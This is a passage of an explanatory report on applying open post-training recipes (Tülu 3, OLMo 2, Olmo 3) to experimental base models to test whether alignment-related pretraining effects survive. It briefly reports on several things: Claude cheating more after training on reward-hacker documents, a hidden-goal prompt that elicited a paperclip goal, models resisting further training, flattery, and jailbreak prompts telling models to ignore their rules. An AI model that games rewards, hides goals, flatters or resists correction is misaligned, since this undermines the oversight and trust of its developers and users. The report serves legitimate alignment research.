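# Running open post-training recipes on experimental base models to test whether pretraining effects survive

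## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Developers train the models behind chatbots in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of ordinary text. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

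Over the past few years, several research groups have changed pretraining in the hope of improving the model that post-training produces. They remove documents that might teach bad habits, or add documents that might teach good ones, and want to know whether the finished assistant behaves differently. Few have the money or staff to design their own post-training, so most apply a published recipe, such as Tülu 3 or its successors in the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI, to every model in the experiment.

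### The stages of training

In pretraining, a developer gathers web pages, books, academic papers and code, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Many developers then add midtraining, a much shorter stage on a selected mix of data. Olmo 3's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, with extra mathematics, code and question answering. A brief extension on long documents followed.

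The result is a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The boundary is not always clean. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, so an Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests with good answers and wraps each pair in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) explain in *Position*.

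Direct preference optimization, or DPO, comes next in many recipes. Each example holds one request $x$, a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a frozen reference, normally a copy of the model after SFT. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls when the model favours the better answer more strongly than the reference does. Because the loss measures change from the reference and sets no common end point, two models that enter DPO with different habits are under no direct pressure to leave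 it with the same ones.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers to math or coding problems, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model trained in the same sequence, with a public checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage.

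### The matched comparison

A pretraining intervention is a deliberate change to the data a base model learns from, and it can remove text or add it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that the internet's many stories about rogue machines lead a model to act like one when it plays the role of an AI. They built a blocklist to catch discussion of AI systems and hostile portrayals of non-human minds such as HAL 9000, then dropped the 9.30% of the pretraining data that it flagged. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents.

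The test of whether such a change matters for the assistant runs as follows.

1. Train two or more base models of the same design and size on the same number of tokens, with the intervention as the only difference. Each condition is an arm of the experiment, for example "filtered" and "unfiltered".
2. Measure the behaviour of interest in every base model, such as how often it picks a harmful option in a set of dilemmas. The difference between two arms is the gap.
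3. Apply one post-training recipe to every arm, with the same data, the same order of stages and the same settings.
4. Repeat the measurement and compare the new gap with the old one.

Every arm gets the same recipe, so any difference between two finished assistants must start in the base models or come from chance, though the recipe may make it larger or smaller.

That inference is only as reliable as the match between the arms, and filtering makes an exact match difficult. If a researcher deletes documents, the filtered model trains on less text. Tice and colleagues replaced the deleted text by sampling again from the documents they had kept, so their filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which only 453.5 billion were unique. In their filtered arm, Minder and colleagues left the harmful documents in place and excluded them from the loss. Their batches match exactly, but the model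 still processes the harmful text as context. Both methods leave a small second difference between the arms in addition to the intended one.

Using the same settings for every arm is also a compromise, because a single learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) may happen to suit one arm better than the others. Nobody can yet predict which rate will suit a given base model, so Ettinger and colleagues tried several for both SFT and DPO.

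### Why a difference between base models settles little

Some studies stop after step 2, which takes far fewer resources. But a base model is made to continue text, which may not mean answering a question correctly. Chan and colleagues point out that a good textbook contains wrong answers so that the author can explain the mistake. A base model given a multiple-choice question may likewise continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. A benchmark would mark this as an error, even though it is plausible textbook text. The score therefore depends partly on what the model has learned and partly on what sort of document the prompt resembles.

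A base model also has no fixed assistant role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who can write many characters. If a researcher formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the base model will write the assistant's lines, but it will write a villain's lines just as readily in a different story. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters. A measurement on the base model therefore depends heavily on which character the prompt elicits, and users interact only with the post-trained model.

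Base-model scores can also mislead about what comes later. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with how the instruction-tuned versions of the same models did on open-ended medical questions. The models came from several developers, each presumably with its own post-training, so some of the scatter may belong to the recipes. In *No Second Run* (2026), most models' scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data:

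$$s(N) \approx s(N_0) + k \log_{10}(N/N_0)$$

Here $s(N)$ is the score after $N$ units of data, $N_0$ is the first amount tested, and the slope $k$ differs from model to model. Two models with the same score at $N_0$ can therefore score differently with more data, and a model that leads at $N_0$ can fall behind one with a steeper slope.

Other evidence suggests that pretraining effects do survive. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), four base models kept the same ranking on software-repair tasks after one shared SFT recipe of 70,000 examples, though the researchers treat this only as a consistency check because the sample is so small. Li and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.9 when they instead measured whether the base model gives a higher probability to the better of two answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces character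 traits to directions in a model's internal activity. Adding a direction from an early pretraining checkpoint to the fully post-trained model's activity still shifted its behaviour. This is good evidence that post-training preserves the internal mechanism behind a trait, but it doesn't show how strongly the trait appears without that intervention.

So the base model is informative about the assistant. Researchers have to measure how much of a particular gap will carry over, and people who have thought hard about it expect quite different answers.

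### Two expectations

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which advanced AI systems turn against their makers. Some critics worried that such stories would end up in training data and help to bring about the behaviour they describe. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* is the reply, and its central claim is that pretraining is "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model". (Alignment here means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.)

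The first argument is that Claude 4, Anthropic's current model when they wrote, behaved much as its post-training taught it to, not like a science-fiction robot. It even seemed to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text does not. Its unintended habits, such as flattery, also looked more like products of what post-training had rewarded. The second argument is that developers devote a growing share of computing power to reinforcement learning on hard problems. The group expected that share to rise from somewhere between 1% and 10% to about half by 2026, and they think this kind of training will instil its own drives, such as a fixation on success. They admit they know of no formal argument linking a stage's share of computing to its share of influence over values.

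Their third argument rests on Hu's 2025 experiment at Anthropic. The experimenters trained Claude on invented documents that described it as a habitual reward hacker, meaning a model that games the scoring of a task without doing the work. Claude then cheated more, but almost every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour at all sharply reduced the cheating. This is their most direct evidence, but it fits the question imperfectly because the experimenters added the documents by fine-tuning after pretraining. The group takes that as a reason to expect weaker effects from ordinary pretraining text, though a footnote allows that it might also have made the habit easier to train away.

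Tice and colleagues expect pretraining to matter more. They define an alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character, and they argue that post-training starts from this prior and only partly overwrites it. They cite work in which models resisted further training and moved back towards their pretraining behaviour. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarises two other studies, which also found it harder to remove the effects of pretraining through post-training than the reverse. Tice and colleagues' own experiment compared matched 6.9-billion-parameter models, and post-training narrowed the differences between arms without eliminating them.

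Both sides appeal to pretraining's share of the computing. Tice and colleagues note that pretraining takes most of it. That was certainly true of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, where pretraining and midtraining took about 47 of the 56 days. The AI Futures Project expects the balance to shift toward post-training. Neither side has shown that a training stage's influence depends on its share of computing at all.

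The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, since a minority influence is still an influence and Tice and colleagues present pretraining as a complement to post-training. In practice, the two sides differ over the kind of post-training and the situations in which behaviour is tested. Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO but not RLVR, the stage for which the AI Futures Project makes its boldest predictions, so their result is not evidence for or against those predictions. A reader also objected under the AI Futures essay that post-training may settle behaviour in the situations it covers and leave the rest to pretraining. Marks and colleagues give a possible example. When they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. It is hard to see what in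 post-training would have taught that, but the prompt forced the premise, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Claude 4 cannot settle the matter either way. Nobody outside Anthropic can train a twin of it on different pretraining data.

### Why small models and open recipes

The most obvious reason to use small models is cost. Tice and colleagues put each of their runs at about 20,000 hours on an H100, Nvidia's data-centre processor. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their accounts, that is around $40,000 an arm. The same accounts put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, so a four-arm experiment at that size would cost about $11 million. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a model in the class of Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090.

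Small models save resources, but they cannot carry out long tasks with tools, so the tests are mostly short multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues knowingly accepted this limit because they preferred several weaker models trained on different data to one or two capable ones. Even then, they did not have the budget to repeat runs with different random seeds.

Most published work on reinforcement learning starts from models whose developers do not release the pretraining data, as Ettinger and colleagues complain, and nobody can study the effect of data they cannot see or change. An open post-training recipe lets a researcher read every safety example the model will be trained on and check whether it overlaps with the pretraining intervention. It also lets a second laboratory run the same recipe on its own base models. Tice and colleagues borrowed a simple recipe partly to leave more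 computing and effort for pretraining.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose, to take invented figures, that an unfiltered base model picks the harmful option 45% of the time and a filtered one 30%.

The effect may persist. After post-training, the two assistants are at, say, 25% and 15%. Both have improved and the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 10, but the filtered model still does better.

Post-training may hide a pretraining effect without removing it. When both assistants score 5%, the pretraining intervention appears to have been pointless. Post-training may have erased the difference, or the recipe may only cover it, in which case a different recipe or a harder test would reveal it. One recipe and one test cannot show which explanation is right. Minder and colleagues saw something similar when they kept the SFT prompts but changed the answers. Their intervention helped less when the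 answers did not match the character they had built in pretraining.

The gap may also grow, with the assistants at 40% and 10%. This can happen if the recipe works better on one arm than the other, or if the intervention shaped a character that the base model seldom plays and post-training then makes that character the default. The order can also flip. In the study by Tice and colleagues, one arm was the most misaligned as a base model but was less misaligned than the untreated baseline after post-training.

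## What the open recipes contain, stage by stage

What the recipe trains into every arm partly determines which of these outcomes a researcher sees. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) built its current recipes on Tülu 3, which it released in November 2024. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied the recipe to Llama 3.1, Meta's family of base models. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, the resulting models scored about two points higher than Meta's own assistants on the paper's average of twelve benchmarks. Ai2 counts prompt collection as the first of four stages, followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR.

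Ai2 published the data for every stage, the training code (open-instruct), the evaluation code, and a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to see which stage changed a behaviour. *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists the same set of checkpoints for the 7B and 13B models of OLMo 2, Ai2's next family of open models.

The final runs take far less compute than pretraining. For the 8B model, SFT took 6 hours on 32 GPUs and DPO took 10 hours on 8. RLVR took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, after another 9 hours to train a helper model. The total is about 860 GPU-hours, some 60% of it for RLVR, compared with roughly 20,000 for each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs. A researcher who borrows the recipe also avoids the many trial runs in which Lambert and colleagues compared mixtures, learning rates and algorithms, but those trials tuned the recipe to Llama 3.1.

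### The supervised fine-tuning mixture

The SFT mixture has 939,344 examples, each a request with an answer.

| Category | Examples | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 334,252 | 35.6% | synthetic problems, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% | Evol-CodeAlpaca, synthetic Python problems |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | WildChat (real users' conversations with GPT-4), No Robots, OpenAssistant |
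| Safety and noncompliance | 110,983 | 11.8% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11.2% | FLAN v2 (older language-processing tasks), SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% | synthetic requests with checkable constraints |

Lambert and colleagues created the synthetic problems by prompting GPT-4o to write a problem suited to a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher. They used about 250,000 descriptions to vary the problems. GPT-4o wrote the math solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. For existing datasets, the group kept answers written by a human or a leading model and replaced the rest with new ones from GPT-4o. Much of the mixture is therefore text from a few commercial models, and SFT pulls every arm of an experiment towards the way those models respond.

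The group also checked for overlap between the training prompts and its benchmarks. It counted a test question as contaminated if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. The code for this check is public, so researchers can use it to check a recipe for overlap with the questions in an alignment test.

SFT minimizes the following loss on each example:

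$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The example has $T$ tokens, and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns that token the probability $p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ given the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's answer and 0 if it belongs to the user's request or the chat template's markers. An answer token adds 0.693 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 0.105 if the probability is 0.9.

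How the code combines these losses across examples matters. Training software often splits a batch into small pieces to save memory. If one piece has an answer of 10 tokens and another has one of 1,000, and the code averages the loss within each piece before averaging the two results, each token of the short answer counts a hundred times as much as a token of the long one. Lambert and colleagues found this while investigating why open-instruct produced weaker models than other software did. They switched to summing the loss, which gives every token the same weight. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the OLMo 2 recipe with Ai2's own scripts, in which the SFT code averaged the loss because that was the default in that version of open-instruct. Ai2's logged run for the 1B model had summed it. The rerun used averaging for both the treated model and the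 control, so the comparison is fair, but the recipe differs slightly from Ai2's. The difference could matter for safety behaviour in particular, since averaging gives a one-line refusal far more weight than summing does.

The other SFT settings for the 8B model are a batch size of 128, at most 4,096 tokens per example, two epochs, and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ that falls linearly to zero. Lambert and colleagues also repeated SFT with different post-training seeds and released the best run. Five seeds at 8B gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, but three seeds at 70B ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

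### The preference pairs and the DPO loss

For the DPO stage, the group reused prompts from SFT, added unused prompts from the same sources, and wrote new ones with explicit constraints. It collected answers to each prompt from four models drawn at random from a pool. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the preferred answer in the pair, and the group picked the rejected answer at random from those with lower means. The 8B mixture has 271,409 pairs and the 70B mixture has 334,302.

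In 19,444 of those pairs, one answer came from the Tülu 3 SFT model itself. Lambert and colleagues found that including these "on-policy" pairs improved the result. If a researcher reuses the published file on a different base model, the pairs are no longer on-policy, because the answers come from Ai2's SFT model and not from the one in training.

Tülu 3 uses a version of DPO that divides by the length of each answer:

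$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

The symbols are the same as in the ordinary DPO loss, with $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its magnitude grows with length. Without dividing by $|y|$, a long answer would affect the loss more than a short one, and human and model judges already tend to favour long answers.

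For example, a better answer might have 200 tokens and a worse one 100. After some training, the model's log-probability is 10 higher than the reference model's for the better answer and 5 lower for the worse one.

1. Per token, the better answer has gained $10/200 = 0.05$ and the worse one has changed by $-5/100 = -0.05$.
2. The difference in brackets is $0.05-(-0.05) = 0.10$.
3. With Tülu 3's $\beta = 5$, the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$.
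4. The loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$.

At the start of DPO the model and the reference are identical, so the difference is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Ordinary DPO would use the undivided difference of 15. With $\beta = 5$ the loss would then be practically zero and the pair would have almost no effect on training, which is why ordinary DPO uses a much smaller constant. At $\beta = 0.1$, a value that Lambert and colleagues tried, the loss would be 0.201. Values of $\beta$ for the two versions are not comparable.

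The constant also affects how long training keeps pushing the model away from its reference. If $m$ is the difference in brackets, the strength of the push is $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta m))$. At $m = 0.5$ that is 0.38 for $\beta = 5$ and 0.54 for $\beta = 2$, so the push lasts longer with the smaller constant. The trial runs are consistent with this. An early SFT model scored 55.7 on average. After three passes of DPO at the same learning rate, it scored 46.8 with $\beta = 2$, 53.4 with $\beta = 5$, 55.2 with $\beta = 10$ and 55.7 with $\beta = 15$. A single pass with $\beta = 5$ raised the score to 57.3, and the group kept that setting, with batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. A DPO run with badly chosen settings can lower a model's score by nine points, more than many pretraining interventions could be expected to add.

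The choice of judge had much less effect on the average score. When five models each labeled the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting assistants scored between 56.6 and 57.3.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

For the last stage, Lambert and colleagues collected 29,946 prompts whose answers a program can check. About half are math problems from the training sets of two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The rest are requests with a constraint such as an exact number of paragraphs. The model tries to maximize

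$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(x)}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right), \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the average reward $v$ over answers $y$ that the model writes to prompt $x$. The second is a penalty based on KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, here the DPO model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The group set the reward $\alpha$ for a correct answer to 10 and used $\beta = 0.05$ for the 8B model, so a divergence of 20 subtracts 1 point of reward. To make up for that, the model has to raise its share of correct answers by 10 percentage points. An answer that reaches the length limit without ending receives $-10$.

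The gains from RLVR were small and concentrated on the tasks it rewarded. The 8B model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints. Its average over all the benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because the group chose which checkpoint to release by its MATH and IFEval scores.

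Tülu 3 ran this stage with PPO, an algorithm that needs a second network to predict the reward. Ai2 has since moved to GRPO, which doesn't need that network. In February 2025 it released Tülu 3.1 8B, which uses the same recipe with GRPO in place of PPO, and reported better results on almost every evaluation. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score $+0.75$ and the others $-0.25$ before scaling. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a weak base model, this will happen on many prompts.

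Experiments also support the order of the stages. Lambert and colleagues found that RLVR could reach the same training reward starting from the SFT model, but stronger starting models usually did better on held-out tests. Ettinger and colleagues also report larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT.

### OLMo 2 1B and Olmo 3

Ai2 adapted Tülu 3 to its OLMo 2 base models. The version for the 1B model is the natural choice for a small experiment. It has 866,138 SFT examples, 8% fewer than Tülu 3, and 378,301 preference pairs, 39% more than Tülu 3 used at 8B. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 1B and 32B models share one SFT mixture, and the learning rates are higher than Tülu 3's.

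OLMo 2's midtraining prepares the model for this recipe. The 1B model trained on another 50 billion tokens at this stage, which raised its GSM8K score from 3.3 to 43.8 before any post-training. About a fifth of those tokens were math and a sixth came from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks that also supplies nearly 90,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples. An experimental base model trained only on filtered web text lacks this preparation.

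Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with new data called Dolci. Dolci Think trains models to write long reasoning before they answer, and Dolci Instruct trains them to answer directly. The Dolci Instruct SFT set has about 2.15 million conversations, more than twice Tülu 3's, and its DPO set has about 260,000 pairs. *WildTrace* (2026), which required a model with exactly known training data, reran all three stages on the 7B base model with the following settings.

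| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Dolci Instruct on Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2 passes, learning rate $5\times10^{-6}$, up to 4,096 tokens | 2 passes, learning rate $8\times10^{-5}$, up to 32K tokens |
| DPO | 1 pass, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$, $\beta = 5$, up to 2,048 tokens | 1 pass, learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$, $\beta = 5$, up to 16K tokens |
| RLVR | PPO, learning rate $3\times10^{-7}$ | GRPO, learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$, 450 steps, 8 answers per prompt |

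As of March 2026, Olmo 3 was the latest release listed in Ai2's release notes. Ai2 has since released at least one point release, Olmo 3.1 32B. Researchers publishing in October 2026 still used the Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 recipes as their open reference points.

### Delta learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that rating the Tülu 3 answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Its alternative needs no judge. It takes one answer from a small model and one from an even smaller model of the same family, and labels the first as better. The paper argues that DPO can improve a model by training on the difference in quality between the two answers, which it calls the delta, even when both are worse than what the model would write unaided.

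SFT pulls a model towards its example answers, whereas DPO pushes it in the direction of the difference between the better and worse answers, and keeps pushing after the model reaches the better one. Geng and colleagues showed this with formatting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta, used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. They then ran DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, and the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels, so that two headings beat three, lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

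The effect on general quality was far milder. The researchers ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own answers marked as better than those of the 3B model. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence, but a larger test is more convincing. The researchers trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs that ranked a 3B model's answers above a 1.5B model's, and the result matched the published Tülu 3 on eleven benchmarks. Generating the data with the 3B model writing the better answers took about 6% of the original computation.

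Ai2 used delta learning for much of Dolci Instruct's preference data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that an LLM judged half of Olmo 3's pairs, whereas GPT-4o judged Tülu 3's. For an experiment on pretraining, delta pairs carry a risk that the benchmark averages do not measure. The larger model, which writes the preferred responses, may differ from the smaller one in more than quality, for example in how readily it refuses, and DPO will also train the model toward that difference. None of these studies tested for this.

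The same paper shows that preference training can shift behaviour its data hardly mentions. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The paper also studies which brands the models recommend. A search of 260,000 preference pairs found the brand in question in three preferred answers and one rejected answer, though it could not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data. Reading every example in an open recipe therefore doesn't tell a researcher everything the recipe will change.

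### Changing only the dataset

SmolTalk is a mixture of about 1.1 million examples that Allal and colleagues built for small chat models. About 70% of its examples are multi-turn conversations, compared with 5% in Tülu 3, and it has more editing, creative writing and advice. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) kept the base model and training settings fixed and changed only the SFT data. They averaged the results over fourteen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math, code and instruction-following.

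| SFT data | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.74 | 31.13 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Orca-AgentInstruct | 47.72 | 32.42 |

SFT helped the small model about half as much as the large one. The 0.33-point gap between Tülu 3 and SmolTalk at 1.7B is probably noise, since Lambert and colleagues saw about the same difference from changing the seed at 8B on a different set of tests. Orca was clearly weaker at both sizes. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the 1.7B model went from solving one problem to three, whether it trained on Tülu 3 or SmolTalk. The 142,000 coding examples in Tülu 3 had almost no measurable effect on its score.

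*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared preference data by running DPO on five public datasets, each time starting from Llama-3.1-8B after Tülu 3 SFT. Tülu 3's preference pairs raised the average test score from 50.09 to 53.96. UltraFeedback, the older collection whose method Lambert and colleagues adapted, raised it to 51.39, and HelpSteer raised it to 50.44. Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming examples, had the lowest result of the five, at 50.16. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the base model, Tülu 3's pairs again came first, but HelpSteer came last. The choice of dataset made more difference on single tests. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Tülu 3's pairs raised Llama's score from 46.8 to 56.8, while UltraFeedback raised it only to 50.3.

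Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people prefer). In four of the five datasets, including Tülu 3's, its preference matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model may be wrong, and many of the pairs may be near ties, but either way a sizeable part of DPO's training data consists of weak or disputed preferences.

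Lambert and colleagues ran the opposite comparison, keeping the SFT mixture fixed and changing the base model. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which Alibaba gave extra pretraining on math, scored 56.4. Removing all the math data from the SFT mixture lowered Llama's score by 8.0 points, less than half of the 17.9-point gap between it and Qwen 2.5 7B. The pretraining difference was still visible after a shared SFT recipe, but without scores for the base models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference SFT removed.

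### The safety examples

The choice of SFT data matters far more for refusals than for the fourteen benchmarks in those comparisons, none of which measures refusals. On Lambert and colleagues' average of six safety tests, the 8B model scored 93.1 after training on Tülu 3's SFT mixture, while Llama 3 base models of the same size trained on other groups' SFT mixtures scored 43.5 and 47.8. Djuhera and colleagues write that SmolTalk covers conversation, rewriting, summaries, math, code and long documents, but they mention no dedicated safety set. Replacing Tülu 3's mixture with SmolTalk would remove about 111,000 safety examples and barely change the benchmark averages.

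Three datasets supply them:

- WildJailbreak (50,000 examples) has harmful requests, both direct and in disguise, and harmless requests that resemble them. A typical disguise is a role-play that asks the model to ignore its rules.
- WildGuardMix (50,000) covers similar ground, and Lambert and colleagues replaced its original answers with new ones from GPT-4o.
- CoCoNot (10,983) is about requests that a model should decline or correct for any of several reasons. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, have no knowable answer, or treat the model as though it were human. It also includes acceptable requests that look similar, and these kept the model from refusing too much.

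Together they make up 11.8% of the SFT mixture. The same datasets account for 63,695 (15%) of the 425,145 prompts that Lambert and colleagues list for the preference stage. That total combines prompts for the 8B and 70B mixtures, so the share in either one may differ.

These examples are the part of the recipe most likely to interfere with an alignment experiment. If the pretraining intervention removes harmful text and the test counts refusals, the recipe directly trains the tested behaviour in every arm, whether or not the pretraining data was filtered. If the intervention concerns how AI systems describe themselves, as in the study by Tice and colleagues, CoCoNot's examples about being human cover the same subject. There may be less overlap outside CoCoNot, because the group removed answers that contained information about models or their developers.

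The safety data is easy to remove. Removing it lowered the 8B model's average safety score after SFT from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills roughly unchanged.

The later stages undo some of SFT's safety gains. The full 8B recipe scored 93.1 on safety after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Most of the loss came on disguised requests. On Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts that tell the model to abandon its rules, the score fell from 88.3 to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, it rose from 90.4 to 93.3. GPT-4o had rated the preference answers on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. None of these directly rewards refusing harmful requests, which may be why refusals weakened as soon as DPO began to optimize for those ratings.

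## Fitting a recipe to a small experimental base model

Ai2 tuned its recipes to fully trained base models. Its OLMo 2 1B, for example, was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens. The base models in pretraining experiments usually have between 150 million and 7 billion parameters and were often trained on a small fraction of that amount of text. Some parts of a recipe won't run on such a model without changes. Others run unchanged but have a different effect than they did on Ai2's models.

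Three studies show the range of choices. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate pretraining runs on the same data fall for the same jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). It post-trained 150 models from DataDecide, Ai2's suite of models with one design pretrained on 25 different datasets. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) started from one early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and pretrained six copies, each on a different final 500 million tokens. Tice and colleagues post-trained the filtered and unfiltered models described earlier.

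| | Chang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1B | 1B | 6.9B |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion | 49.5 billion | 550 billion |
| SFT examples | 866,138 | 100,000 | 2.15 million, plus multiple-choice questions |
| Preference pairs | 378,301 | 60,000 | 270,000 |
| Source of the recipe | OLMo 2 1B | Tülu-style SFT, UltraFeedback pairs | Olmo 3 (Dolci Instruct) |

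### Weights

Pretraining software and post-training software often store the same model in different layouts. To use DataDecide's models with Ai2's open-instruct code, Chang and colleagues renamed and split the weight tensors to match the layout of Llama models in a standard library. A mistake at this step can be hard to notice, because a model with a few misplaced weights may still load and produce passable text.

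They therefore ran the same inputs through the original code and the converted model and compared the logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. They decided in advance that no logit could differ by more than 0.001 and that the two versions had to agree on the most likely next token in at least 99.9% of positions. The largest difference was 0.00042, and the two versions agreed at every position. One check per model size was enough because all models of one size share an architecture.

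The arms also need to stop at comparable points in pretraining. Some of DataDecide's 150M and 300M runs had continued well past their planned length, so Chang and colleagues took every 150M model at step 37,500 and every 300M model at step 45,000.

### Tokenizer, chat template and opening token

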